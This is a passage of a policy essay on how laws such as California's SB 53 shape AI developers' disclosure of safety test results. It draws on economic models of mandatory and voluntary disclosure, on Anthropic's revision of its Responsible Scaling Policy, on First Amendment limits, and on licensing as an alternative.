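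Some of this silence may mean the law is working. Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) found that companies engaged in greenwashing tended to communicate less with investors about the environment after the European Union introduced its Green Claims Directive. They found no such link for communication with consumers. Investors lose nothing of value when a company stops making claims it could not support, but they lose useful information when honest companies go quiet too.

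People who follow AI policy have worried that SB 53 could discourage executives from discussing catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to discuss it on a podcast, but it prohibits them from making false statements about it, so a cautious lawyer might tell them to avoid the subject. The ban could then suppress warnings as well as reassurance, because a statement that exaggerates a danger can also be false. Developers have not stopped discussing these risks so far. For example, Anthropic's S-1 mentions human extinction. But a company selling stock has its own legal reasons to list risks, so the S-1 is weak evidence of how freely its researchers will speak elsewhere.

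### Testing less

If a law makes developers publish every test result, they may run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. They show that this information is worth less to a firm that must publish it.

For example, suppose one of the untested developers among the ten considers running the test and thinks each of the five scores equally likely. While disclosure is voluntary, it can publish a 30, 40 or 50 and withhold a 10 or 20, which would leave it indistinguishable from the other silent developers. It would earn $34.3 million on average, compared with $25.7 million if it did not test, so it would pay up to $8.6 million for the test.

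Now suppose the law requires developers to publish all results, and they obey. Customers know that a developer with no published results has not tested, and they pay it $30 million. A developer that tests also earns $30 million on average, since good and bad scores balance out, so the test is worth nothing to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the test keeps some value because a firm can adjust its price to what it learns, but less than under voluntary disclosure.

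Compulsory disclosure can leave the public better or worse off, because customers see the bad results that firms would have hidden, but firms run fewer tests and so discover fewer good results. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, was more favorable to compulsion. In that model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more about their assets before they investigate. AI developers usually know more about their models than anyone else.

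For catastrophic risk, the case for mandatory disclosure is in one way stronger than in these economic models, because hiding a bad result could do far more harm than failing to discover a good one. But the case is also weaker, because discouraging tests could leave an AI system more dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns the risk, whereas an AI developer can fix a problem that a test reveals, even if it never publishes the result.

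Polinsky and Shavell also find that disclosure rules make no difference if firms are strictly liable for all the harm they cause. Customers expect full compensation, so they do not need to know the risk, and the firm's price already reflects that risk. This no longer holds if the firm cannot pay for the harm, which is one reason disclosure matters especially for catastrophes.

Higher penalties for hiding results may not increase disclosure. In Dye's 2017 model, raising the damages for concealment, or the chance of detecting it, makes sellers disclose less often, because buyers who expect to collect damages will pay more for a product whose seller has kept quiet. A fine paid to the state should not have this effect, because it does not compensate the buyer.

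The FTC requires evidence for advertised claims, so a developer that runs fewer tests must limit its claims accordingly. A developer is legally safest when it runs few tests and describes them modestly, which may tell the public very little.

### Rewriting a promise before breaking it

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. A later version contained an escape clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

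On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the implied promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) gave another reason in its announcement. The company had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models had reached a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive.

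A law against misstatements barely applies to a promise that a company withdraws openly. If an official challenged the original promise as misleading, Anthropic could point to the escape clause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, nonetheless argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic, who recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. These conversations could be evidence of how the company wanted people to understand the policy. But securities and consumer laws protect investors and customers, and someone who only stopped criticizing Anthropic may be neither. Mowshowitz also thought it better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it silently later.

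Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change, which he led. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause for years if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think it had made unreasonable calls.

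This is the condition qF ≥ g from the company's point of view. Under the promise to pause, the company stood to lose a great deal by honestly reporting danger, which raised g, the gain from a false report. Dropping the promise reduces the temptation to misreport a test, but it also removes an obstacle to releasing a dangerous model.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. The reports give officials more factual claims to check. Williams and Freund welcomed this change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and on balance preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. But they pointed out that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other developers would weaken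 their promises without publishing more.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, so an official checking the company's conduct against it would first have to work out which version applied.

### Admitting the danger and releasing anyway

An accurate report protects outsiders only if someone reads it and acts. Under Anthropic's new policy, the company could proceed even if a Risk Report described a high risk. According to Karnofsky, it would then have to explain how its models and safeguards compared with competitors' and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

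Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets truthfully reports that its new model has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 billion. The model would earn the developer $5 billion and give 20 million customers benefits worth $500 each, so the expected harm exceeds the total benefit of $15 billion. But if the harm would fall evenly on 8 billion people, each customer's share of the expected harm is only $2.50, so a selfish customer who believes the report will still buy.

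An insurer might do little better at preventing the release. If it covers at most $20 billion, its expected payout is $200 million, and the developer can afford that premium out of its $5 billion profit. Investors can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, and they too would favor the release.

SB 53 does not let California block a model because an honest summary is alarming. The state could try a public nuisance claim, as it has against OpenAI, but it would have to persuade a judge that the danger was unreasonable.

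An alarming report could still lead legislators to act. Karnofsky suggests the new policy might convince officials that they cannot leave safety to the companies. Williams and Freund, however, expect that a report that called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment would cause much less reaction than a pause would have.

### Requiring tests and protecting honest mistakes

A law that tells developers what to test could prevent them from testing less. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything they learn. But officials rarely know enough to exercise that control. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

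Tests for frontier AI are hard to specify in advance. In its February policy, Anthropic said it could not specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A compulsory list of tests could set a minimum, but developers might learn to pass those tests and neglect other dangers.

A more modest rule would require every developer to state which tests on a standard list it had run on the released model and which it had not. The developers with 10 and 20 could then no longer pass for developers that had not tested, and unraveling would be more likely to work. A developer that falsely denied running a test would be making a simple misstatement of fact. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors cannot establish that a firm has no hidden results, but they note that the state can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath.

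Developers may also speak more freely if the law protects honest mistakes. Congress tried this in 1998, when companies were afraid to discuss whether their computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, a plaintiff suing over a false statement on that subject generally had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the company knew the statement was false, meant to mislead or was reckless.

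Extending SB 53's good-faith exemption to the UCL and the FTC Act would reduce the legal risk of publishing a detailed system card. It would also lower q for dishonest developers, who could claim they had made honest mistakes. A legislature could limit that damage by protecting only developers that publish their methods, keep the underlying records and promptly correct errors.

### What the First Amendment allows

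The Constitution gives governments more freedom to punish commercial lies than to make companies speak. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Lies outside commerce get more protection, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. SB 53's ban also covers statements outside advertising, so a developer might rely on *Alvarez* to defend a false statement in a policy debate. California could answer that the developer was making factual claims about its own product, as Nike was when it described its factories.

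Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. It is much harder to make a business give its opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court found those requirements probably unconstitutional because they compelled companies to express views on controversial subjects.

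A developer could argue that a compulsory assessment of catastrophic risk does the same, since experts disagree about how large the risk is. The state could reply that a model's ability to help make a weapon is a property of a product, not a political opinion. The law would be safest from challenge if it required only facts, such as which tests the developer ran, on which version, how many times and with what scores. Officials can also check these facts most easily. A rule that made developers declare their models "dangerous" would face a much stronger challenge.

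### Power to stop a release

Only a power to block releases deals directly with a developer that is honest about a danger and willing to impose it on others. The Food and Drug Administration has this power over new drugs, which a company cannot sell until it has shown the agency that they are safe and effective. Under a similar rule for AI, staying silent or skipping tests would not help a developer, because it would need evidence to get permission to release.

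Nobody can show convincingly that models in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity pose a low risk or a high one. If developers had to prove safety, officials would block those models, perhaps for years, but if officials had to prove danger, they would have to let the models through. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough, but those third parties would face the same uncertainty.

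A power to block a model's release would also make lying more tempting. If an honest report kept a model off the market for a year, and each month was worth $500 million, a false report would gain the developer $6 billion. With a 20% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be $30 billion to offset that gain. A licensing law would need to set far larger penalties than SB 53 does, or have officials run the decisive tests.
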